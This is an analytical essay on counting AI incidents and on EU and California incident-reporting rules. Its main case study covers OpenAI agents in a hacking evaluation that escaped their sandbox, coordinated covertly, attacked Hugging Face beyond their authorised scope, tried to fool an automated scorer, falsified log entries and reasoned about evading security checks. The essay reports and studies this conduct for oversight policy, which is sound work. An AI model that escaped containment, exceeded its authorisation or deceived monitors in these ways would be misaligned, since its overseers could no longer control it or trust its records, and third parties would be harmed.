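Allmendinger and colleagues needed a consistent rule for counting incidents because they were comparing them with the risks companies had disclosed to investors. Their rule counts one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, and treats later lawsuits, investigations, fines and recalls as part of it. They narrowed their 9,001 incidents to the 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event.

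To apply the rule, they grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then asked a language model to divide each group into incidents. The model had to join records of the same occurrence, or of the same continuous episode involving the same system and company. It had to keep apart separate occurrences of the same kind, the same harm caused by different companies, and articles about trends. They had it keep records apart when unsure, because failing to merge two records leaves a duplicate, whereas merging them wrongly erases an incident. This is sensible for a study that needs to preserve each case, but it tends to inflate the total.

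The cases of the pharmacy's 200 customers would probably count as one continuous episode if the fault lasted a week. If it lasted two years and affected branches in several countries, a coder could reasonably call them separate occurrences of the same kind. The answer would also depend on press coverage, because the method groups records rather than victims. One incident in the study is a test that found higher error rates for Black speakers in speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It counts as one incident, despite involving five companies, because it entered the database as a single record.

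The OECD monitor, by contrast, may count a single event several times. Mengesha and colleagues report that it processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event published more than four days apart may become separate entries. A death, the family's lawsuit and the eventual settlement could each produce an entry.

The monitor can also count an article about many events as one event. On 29 August 2026 it filed a report that a UK-funded observatory had counted over 300 cases of AI systems escaping control, lying or otherwise misbehaving in July. The entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, is labelled an AI incident because, according to its AI-generated explanation, the harms were direct and significant. The explanation mentions injury through cyberattacks and disruption to digital infrastructure, but the harm types listed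 on the entry are "public interest" and "psychological". Any of the alleged events that already had their own entries now appear twice. The clustering rule would not necessarily fix this. It would keep the trend report separate from the events it describes, but the report could remain in the dataset as its own incident.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much the total depends on what is counted. They set out to count the conversations in which US users sought support and a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. For 2025 they found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AIID had only 12 matching entries, but these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two entries that described widespread problems. Their own estimate,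 based on chatbot usage data, was about 4 million conversations.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

Settling on a unit would still not make the count a measure of danger. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. In symbols,

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

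where $N$ is the number of recorded harms, $E$ is exposure, $h$ is the rate of harm per use, and $r$ is the share of harms that reach the database. The following numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of a chatbot ($E$) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harms per use ($h$) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual harms ($E \times h$) | 100 | 150 |
| Share recorded ($r$) | 10% | 20% |
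| Recorded harms ($N$) | 10 | 30 |

Harms have risen by half, although the database shows them tripling, and each use of the chatbot has become half as dangerous. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot should care mainly about the fall in $h$, while a health service planning for casualties needs to know about the extra 50 victims.

If the share of harms recorded, $r$, stays the same from year to year, it cancels out when an analyst compares the two counts, and dividing by the growth in use gives the change in $h$. That is a large assumption. A harm enters a database only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI, records it and tells somebody who publishes it, and the database's editors then find the report and decide that it fits their definition. A shocking chatbot reply that an American user posts online will pass these stages easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain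 neighbourhoods in a country with little English-language press may never be noticed. Journalists are more likely to look for similar cases after a few famous ones, which raises $r$ even if nothing else changes.

In the self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm separately instead of relying on database counts. By their estimate, US users sought support in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations with harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%.

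These figures are rough because the researchers took OpenAI's data on how its models answered difficult test conversations and applied them to all the main chatbots. The test conversations may have been harder than ordinary ones, which would make the estimated harmful share too high in both years. The figures are also estimates of bad answers, not injuries. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 58.6% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, and a 9.8% probability that the rate had risen without a fall in use. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

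Their method begins by asking how many events of a given kind occur in a given period among a given group with a given exposure. For misaligned conduct, the question might be how many companies that let AI agents edit their files lose files in a year to a deletion nobody requested. The unit is then the company, so a company that loses a thousand files counts once. As with drug reports, the denominator is missing, which here is the number of companies that had given agents that access.

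## The European Union's definition of a serious incident

Misclassifying an event has more serious consequences under the European Union's AI Act than in an incident database, where an editor can correct the entry later. A company that fails to report a serious incident risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025). The definition therefore has to make clear to companies which events they must report.

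Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an AI system's incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

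This definition is close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident, although clause (c) lacks the word "serious". The AI system's behaviour must have led to harm or, under clause (c), a breach of the law. The system's aims are irrelevant. If a hiring tool rejects women, the event is the same under Article 3(49) whether the tool had poor training data or had learned a wrong goal.

### What counts as serious

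The Act does not define most of these terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed definitions in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

The proposed test for harm to health resembles the one in drug safety. It covers life-threatening illness, a hospital stay and even temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also covers psychological disease that keeps a person from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning.

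A disruption of infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. It may be serious if it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Signs that it is irreversible include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a disabled power substation that would take years to replace.

Under the Commission's draft, clause (c) would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission reasons that the reporting duty applies only to serious incidents, but the clause contains no requirement about scale. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the draft's examples of indirect harm, which include one person who is refused a loan because a credit-scoring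 system wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. These tests suit a car or a building better than a bank balance, so it is unclear whether clause (d) would cover an AI agent emptying someone's savings account. For environmental damage, the Commission borrows from existing law and considers how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is.

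### From a misread scan to a report

The AI system's failure counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect. In the Commission's first example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a doctor relies on the analysis and misdiagnoses the patient, who suffers harm.

Suppose the system marks a scan as clear when it shows a tumour. The doctor sends the patient home, and six months later she needs emergency surgery. The misreading is a malfunction because the system did not perform as intended, and the surgery is serious harm to her health. If the doctor would probably have found the tumour in time without the false result, the malfunction was a cause of that harm, even though the doctor made the decision to send her home. The malfunction was not a cause if the patient would have needed the same surgery anyway.

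The Commission would exclude harm that results from a user's unexpected error. If the doctor had used the system on an animal scan as a joke and then mixed up the files, the provider would not have to report the harm. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Harm from a mistake that the provider could reasonably have foreseen would be harder to exclude.

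No one has to establish what objective the system was pursuing. It may have been inaccurate, or it may have learned to give doctors the answer they seemed to expect.

The diagnostic software in the example, which detects disease from scans, would normally be a medical device. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting system. The Commission reads the Act as applying the same limit to many AI systems that run critical infrastructure, so clause (b) may produce few reports from the companies it most obviously concerns. A crash like the one in Tempe would fall outside Article 73, because the Act leaves AI in motor vehicles to vehicle law. A count of deaths caused by AI that relied on these reports would therefore miss many of them.

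### When a company has to report

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as lifts and toys. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a provider to report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

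The outer time limits start when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the serious incident. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that doubted this link could argue that the time limits had not started.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, changes to log files and overwriting training data. This rule helps preserve the version of the system that investigators would need for a replay.

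Separate rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, not for the underlying models, so the details come from Commission guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises the deadlines in the Commission's reporting template for these models.

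| Event | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | No such category | 5 days |
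| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). Stealing a model's weights does not itself injure anyone or cut off electricity, but the thief could later run the model without its safeguards. In the OECD's terms, the theft could be a hazard even if no harm has followed. The category may also be the most likely to include misaligned conduct. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would presumably trigger a report, as would one that attacked another company's network without instructions. Loss of control, which the Code defines separately as a risk for providers to assess, has no reporting deadline of its own.

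These providers must also include a root cause analysis in their reports, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any failure of the safeguards. An assessor looking for misaligned conduct would probably find this analysis more useful than the category of harm. Providers must add any patterns that can reasonably be connected to the incident, which may include data on near misses. They do not have to report a near miss that has no connection to a serious incident.

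In one recent case, the conduct of AI agents came to the regulator's attention without obvious serious harm. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative German website for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents between 11 May and 2 July. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four cybersecurity experts attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents.

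In September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report and that officials were examining it. The incident fits most naturally under cybersecurity breaches, because it involved attempts to exploit security flaws. The argument for reporting it would be weaker under the four outcomes in Article 3(49) alone, because the published account mentions no injury or lasting damage. Filing the report does not settle whether this was a serious incident, and the Commission does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing.

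### Which rules apply now

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the starting date of Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act and applies from 2 August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. Until they apply, it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind,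 so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Even then, the reporting duty will not cover many systems. The Omnibus keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If a bank bought a credit-scoring system in November 2027, left it unchanged and discovered in 2029 that it had discriminated against thousands of people, the provider would not have to file an Article 73 report. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

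The Commission's guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft that September and accepted comments until 7 November. It had not published a final version by summer 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the newly adopted Omnibus. Latham & Watkins noted that the draft contained many placeholders, so the tests for serious harm could still change.

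### Should a reporting duty wait for harm?

The main advantage of a harm trigger is that outsiders can check it. A hospital has a record of the patient's surgery, and a factory owner has a bill for the broken machine. Neither needs to know how the model works internally. Judgements about a system's aims would probably be at least as unreliable as the Harvard reviewers' judgements of negligence, and a company judging its own model would have a reason to call a wrong goal an ordinary error.

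The trigger also limits the number of reports. The Commission worries that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that required no action. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include temporary downtime and misclassifications, and a large provider might have thousands of these in a week.

This advantage is smaller for fundamental rights. A woman rejected by a hiring system cannot see how it treated the other applicants, so large-scale discrimination may go unnoticed until somebody analyses the results. Even when an injury is visible, the provider has to judge its cause.

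Vague terms are another difficulty. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports broad industry criticism of terms the Act leaves undefined or describes loosely. The draft does not resolve all of them. The Commission first infers from the Act's wording that a malfunction is not an incident, then advises against strictly distinguishing the two. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies assessing seriousness uniformly as a key problem. If authorities in two countries set the threshold differently, comparing their totals would be little help in judging which country had the more dangerous AI systems.

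"Irreversible" also seems too strict. Suppose an AI system blacks out a whole country for two days, and engineers then restore power without having to rebuild anything. The blackout would probably not meet clause (b). It might still be reportable if people died, but linking individual deaths to a blackout takes longer than detecting the blackout itself.

Other EU laws partly fill this gap. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires operators of essential services to report events that have caused or could cause severe disruption, including some near misses. But as DLA Piper points out, such laws focus on whether the service failed, whatever technology caused the failure. So regulators might learn of the blackout promptly without learning that an AI system caused it.

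The definition's most serious weakness is that it excludes near misses. The Commission's first stated aim for the reporting duty is an early warning system, but Article 73 requires a report only after someone has suffered serious harm. If an operator stops a dangerous action in time, the provider does not have to report it, even if the AI system would try it again. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

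Requiring reports of all misaligned conduct would bring back the disputes about what a model was aiming for. A better option would be to keep the harm trigger and add a short list of events that are easy to verify and dangerous even before anyone is hurt. The Code already does this with stolen weights. Investigators can often tell from server logs whether the weights left a company's network, without deciding what the model was trying to achieve.

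## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's reporting law

California's law on advanced AI also requires most incidents to be reported only if they cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences, but nobody was injured. California's position was that the intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold. People who study such systems also disagree about whether the intrusion was a case of misalignment.

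### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each one received a target program with a specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do at their best. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

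OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an internal service to exchange messages with other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents overloaded the internal service on 4 July, and the next day investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

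Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, but says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

The agents got past the rebuilt containment within a day.

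| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
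| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about other activity by agents inside the company |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

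Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised them from its investigation.

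According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a private file from a user's account and broke into software that a customer of another company, Modal, was running on Modal's service.

The damage could have spread much further, because many developers build on models downloaded from Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset.

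### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

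About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw cannot yield the hidden data in 30% to 40% of its tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from this group.

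Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained this way, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer. In fact, OpenAI had never set up the scorer to read the transcripts, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

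The transcripts show that some agents knew they were exceeding their authorization, contradicting Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote, using an abbreviation for Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

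It is debatable whether writing such a sentence amounts to knowing something, but the agents could at least represent the difference between the target they had permission to attack and a company they did not. Most of them joined the attack on the company anyway. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

The exact figures should be read with some caution. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. They warn that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their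 conclusions except what they note in the text.

### What California's law counts as critical

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident" (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The report goes to the state, not to the public.

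The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of model weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury | Not met, because there were no injuries |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not met, because the damage was far too small |
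| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Not met, whether or not OpenAI lost control, because there were no injuries |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count | Disputed |

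A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on the statute's list, which includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the control of its developer or user. The agents did both in July, but the intrusion was too small to fall into the second category.

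The first and third categories require only one injury, so luck can determine whether an incident qualifies. Suppose the agents had looked for clues about the scorer on a hospital's network and crashed a system that nurses used to check drug doses. If one patient had received the wrong dose and become ill, OpenAI might have had to report a loss of control. The agents' reasoning, their instructions and the failure of the sandbox could all have been the same as in July.

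California's definition of a critical safety incident matters in other states too. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reports of "safety incidents", which included a frontier model autonomously behaving in ways that no user had requested. The July intrusion would have met that description. But such an incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion did not qualify. New York later replaced this definition with California's.

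### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Only the fourth category could cover an event without physical injury or enormous losses. An incident must meet all three of its elements. Arnold and Llerena examined each element in July, and the August reports added a good deal of evidence on the first.

That element is deception aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Wijk and colleagues later found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully falsified at least one entry, although all the cases the investigators saw were small tests. In the cases they examined, the agents'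 stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. The clearest were misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code at Hugging Face.

OpenAI agrees that the models tried to trick the scorer, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

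It seems likely that at least some of the agents' conduct met the first element, even if fooling a scorer doesn't count. A lawyer for OpenAI could also argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. It measures how well a model performs, so fooling it is more like cheating in an exam than disabling an alarm. But Wijk and colleagues report that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks as well, including OpenAI's. One of their examples is faking the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure runs, which is deceptive and aimed at the developer's own systems.

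The second element excludes any evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". For example, if a company builds a test of whether a model will lie to its overseers, and the model lies, the company does not have to report the result. ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack an assigned target. As Arnold and Llerena argue, OpenAI did not design it to make models deceive their developer or attack a real company, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

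The third element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena observe that better hacking skills can make a model more dangerous, but so can most other improvements in capability. An intrusion that caused limited financial loss and no injury is also far less severe than a disaster that kills more than 50 people.

However, OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of an automated collective of agents attacking without authorisation, and as a critical shift in the security landscape. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". These descriptions support the claim that AI agents have become more dangerous to computer networks, but they do not establish that a catastrophe of the size the law describes is materially more likely.

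It would help to know whether the agents would have done something much worse if it had served their purpose, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI left this out of scope, along with how the behaviour arose in training. There is a little evidence that some agents would not have. One had obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and it held back from doing so on ethical grounds, although it continued with other parts of the attack. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account.

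Arnold and Llerena object that the law has the order backwards. A report is supposed to help the government judge how dangerous an event was, but under the fourth category a developer has to judge the danger before it knows whether it must report. The developer also has an obvious interest in concluding that it need not report.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports California's position that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That position is plainly correct for the three categories that require harm. It is defensible for the fourth, but the August evidence of deception makes it less clear than it appeared in July.

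Even if the law had applied, the state would have learned little that OpenAI did not volunteer. The company disclosed its role the day after it made the connection, well within the 15-day limit, and a mandatory report requires little more than the date and a brief summary. A duty to report matters more for a company that would prefer not to disclose. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Their competitors may have had no such failures, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

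### Misalignment, a faulty reward or a failed sandbox

The case for calling this misalignment is that hundreds of agents did something nobody had authorised, and many of them noted that it was out of scope. OpenAI itself calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, attributes the intrusion to a faulty reward on an assigned task. On this view, the agents did what their training had rewarded, and the people who designed the rewards made the error. OpenAI's report contains good evidence for this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing of the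 surrounding computer systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident.

An event caused by a faulty reward is still misalignment, even on Carlsmith's narrow reading, because a model trained by such a reward to seek a passing score by any available means has the wrong objective. The agents pursued that objective competently, so making them more capable would not obviously have helped. OpenAI found that letting agents reason for longer could make them more likely to join the message exchange.

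Khlaaf's view is more convincing against the idea that the agents developed hostile aims of their own. It is also the better guide to who was responsible, because OpenAI chose the rewards and set the impossible tasks, though unintentionally. But a reward for the assigned task cannot easily explain why some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that called this kind of help "altruistic". OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when it gave them a tool for doing so, and it believes the habit spread to settings where it had not provided one. If so, training was still the cause, but the problem lay in how the models generalised from it as well as in the reward for a single task.

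The security expert Dan Guido regards the event as a containment failure with the safeguards off. OpenAI had removed the filters, asked the models to hack and put them in an environment that did not contain them. Some evidence also supports this view. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products. OpenAI also estimates that a monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI, whose own products are in question, and it describes some of its experiments on these safeguards as preliminary.

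A weak sandbox can explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried or why most of those in contact with one another joined in. As in the Tempe crash, more than one failure was probably necessary. A secure sandbox would have prevented the intrusion, and it probably would not have happened if the agents had given up on impossible tasks.

The choice between these views makes a practical difference to anyone who keeps a record of AI incidents.

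| View of the event | How an assessor would class it | What a rate would be measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Misaligned conduct, with harm recorded separately | All agents that had an opportunity to exceed their task |
| Faulty reward | A design error by the developer. It is also misaligned conduct if the assessor accepts that a bad reward can produce a wrong objective | Agents trained with similar rewards |
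| Failed containment | A security breach at the developer | Tests run without the usual safeguards |

An assessor who accepted only the third view would record no misaligned conduct, and the event would provide no warning about agents in ordinary use except that companies should build better sandboxes. An assessor who accepted only the first might apply the rate from these evaluations to commercial products. If OpenAI's test is right, that could overestimate the danger by a factor of a hundred or more.

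The intrusion is best classified as misaligned conduct that OpenAI's rewards encouraged and its poor containment allowed to reach a third party. It was not misuse, because OpenAI asked the agents to attack test programs, not Hugging Face. Whether it was also an AI adverse event depends on the harm. The stolen credentials, copied code and days of repair work were real harms, and would probably make this an incident under the OECD's definition. But they fall well short of the deaths, serious injuries or ruinous losses that most definitions of serious harm describe. On the published evidence, the intrusion was misaligned conduct that did no serious harm, although it came much closer to doing so than the game-playing system that ran past its coin.

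### Reporting before anyone is hurt

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047. It would have made a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour reportable if that behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September, when Pho interviewed people about the case, Wiener was calling the narrower law a mistake.

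Arnold and Llerena want a broader trigger that would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but it would no longer be necessary, because it is so hard to prove. More generally, they argue that a company should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

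Whether an event is "unexpected" depends on who is judging. A developer that has watched its models cheat for years might not be surprised by another case. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report, which found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt required its own report, the Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands that called for no action. Arnold and Llerena propose reducing the burden with periodic reports, in which companies could combine events and leave out identifying details. For urgent cases, a company could send a short notice first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem.

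Their proposals also cover models that the public cannot use. The model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release, so a law focused on released products would have missed it. They warn that if the law requires companies to report the results of risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a company can avoid awkward reports by testing less.

OpenAI promises in its report to set internal triggers for escalating incidents by severity. The behaviours it lists include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls. An incident can qualify without an injury and without anyone deciding whether the model meant to deceive. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The list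 is sensible, but it binds only OpenAI, and the alerts go to the company's own staff. A state could adopt something similar without adding much work, since a company that already sorts such events for its own purposes would only have to pass on a summary.

The clearest test for a state to borrow would be whether an agent had, without permission, entered or altered a computer system that the developer doesn't control. Investigators can often answer that question from server logs, as they can with stolen model weights, and the EU's reporting template already covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

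Such a test might have produced a report before the intrusion. On 26 May, during unrelated research, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create files and run a small application on Hugging Face's platform. If OpenAI had recognised this at once, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 10 June, a month before the attack. But OpenAI might well not have recognised it, since the team that noticed unauthorised internet access around that date did not prompt a wider response. A report on the 5 July discovery would not have been due until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Reports filed under a slow deadline can still help other companies learn from an event, but preventing the next step of an ongoing event would take a deadline of a day or two.

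Earlier reports would not settle why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations after such incidents, to establish the basic facts and then find what caused the behaviour. Investigators would check whether particular training runs had reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower findings first. A full investigation would directly test Khlaaf's explanation, which the six-day investigation could not do. Arnold and Llerena would also give public authorities investigative powers, so that investigations would not depend on a company's willingness to invite outsiders in.

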